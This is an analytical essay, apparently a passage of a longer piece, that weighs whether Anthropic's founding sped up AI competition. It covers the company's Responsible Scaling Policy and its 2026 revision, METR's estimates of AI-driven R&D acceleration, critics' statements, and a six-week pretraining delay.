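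Anthropic's restraint didn't last. In April 2023 TechCrunch described an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Training it would take about 10^25 calculations, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3. The plan alarmed supporters who had expected the company to stay a little behind, although Anthropic had never said it would stop building larger models. That July, Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer's browser.

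Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic that month and resigned in 2026, describes the change in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually, according to Zarkesh, it came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Zarkesh saw only the later part firsthand, but the public record of the earlier years fits the description.

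### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised not to release models above certain levels of dangerous capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and to pause if it couldn't develop them in time. Amodei hoped that competitors would make similar promises and that governments would eventually turn them into law.

Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, welcomed the policy because it made protective measures urgent. He also wrote that voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation, and that a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk further. Others disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it seemed to assume that a company can scale responsibly and that continuing to scale is normal.

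Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best example the founders have of a practice that spread to other companies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. But Christiano and others outside Anthropic were promoting such policies to the whole industry, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

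In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, a change Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do has value only if the company keeps it when they don't stop. The usual defense of such a change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this leaves the decision to the judgment of the company's leaders, which the original policy tried to constrain.

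The change does less damage to the research than to the argument that Anthropic sets an example for competitors. They may have copied the policy in 2023 partly because Anthropic had made a real sacrifice, and they could now copy the retreat from it too.

### How fast was Anthropic moving in 2026?

METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

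The estimate depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, a rate of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

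Readers can't check all of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

METR's findings make it hard to argue that Anthropic is only keeping up with the frontier in order to study it. They don't show how much Anthropic is speeding up the whole industry, which would require knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

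METR's access also counts in Anthropic's favor, because METR published conclusions unwelcome to the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

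### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and many academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

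The signatories agree about Anthropic's branding but not about how fast AI should advance. They include the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to accelerate it. Their signatures show how much trust Anthropic has lost, but they are little evidence of whether its founding sped up AI. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote "AI Safety via Debate" with Amodei, also signed, although he had once argued for larger language models himself.

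In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who denied that Anthropic speaks for the safety community. Adler said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that it had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he isn't sure whether it's moral to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than competitors would. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

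### The six-week delay

Amodei had begun trying to change those circumstances, at least in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. The founders' theory predicts this, but those companies gave up nothing by agreeing. The idea wasn't Anthropic's alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

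On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

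In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses little progress.

The shorter waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept to 14 days during a period of very fast progress, the group expects the wait to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

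The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that Amodei's offer lowers the speed to 85. The comparison is fair for capabilities, but it leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security around the next model could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

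### Was the research useful?

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's safety research was useful. Researchers elsewhere have built on its work on transformers and on training with AI feedback. Even Zarkesh, who no longer thinks the company's overall effect is clearly good, credits it with valuable alignment research.

Critics reply that such research makes models polite and marketable without solving the harder problem of controlling systems more capable than people. They are right that it hasn't solved that problem, but research can be useful without doing so. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of the company as a whole in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), suggesting that the best available option may still not be good enough.

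### Did it need a new company?

The evidence here is much less favorable to the founders. OpenAI and DeepMind were developing similar methods for using human feedback and written rules at about the same time, so comparable work would probably have appeared within a year or so even without the move.

Interpretability of large models is the best counterexample, since outsiders couldn't get GPT-3's parameters. Continuity of the research is another, because a safety group that stayed at OpenAI might have struggled to get compute, as the Superalignment team later did. And no one could test the argument about setting an example from inside OpenAI, because it requires a separate company that competes for customers and recruits. These are reasons for an independent laboratory with access to large models, but they don't show that it had to lead the field.

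### Did the benefits outweigh faster competition?

Nobody can answer this with much confidence. It requires estimating how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of Anthropic, and how much safer it will be. The evidence for the first is mostly indirect and includes the reported effect on ChatGPT's release, Amodei's concession, METR's findings and the accounts of former employees. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and that its distrust of competitors made cooperation harder. If Anthropic's case for racing its rivals depends on their being reckless, its leaders have a motive to believe that they are.

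The best evidence that Anthropic improved safety at other companies would be a demanding safety practice that competitors adopted and kept because of Anthropic. Some of its practices have spread, including published safety frameworks and, more recently, employee-level access for outside evaluators, which a White House accord has encouraged across the industry. Anthropic itself dropped its most demanding practice, a promise to stop even if its competitors didn't.

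On balance, the founding probably intensified competition, and the effect has grown as Anthropic moved from withholding Claude to competing for the lead. Whether the move was worthwhile depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. Better habits across the industry may justify losing a few months if careful engineering is enough, but not if alignment needs many more years of research, as Lifland and his colleagues think it does.
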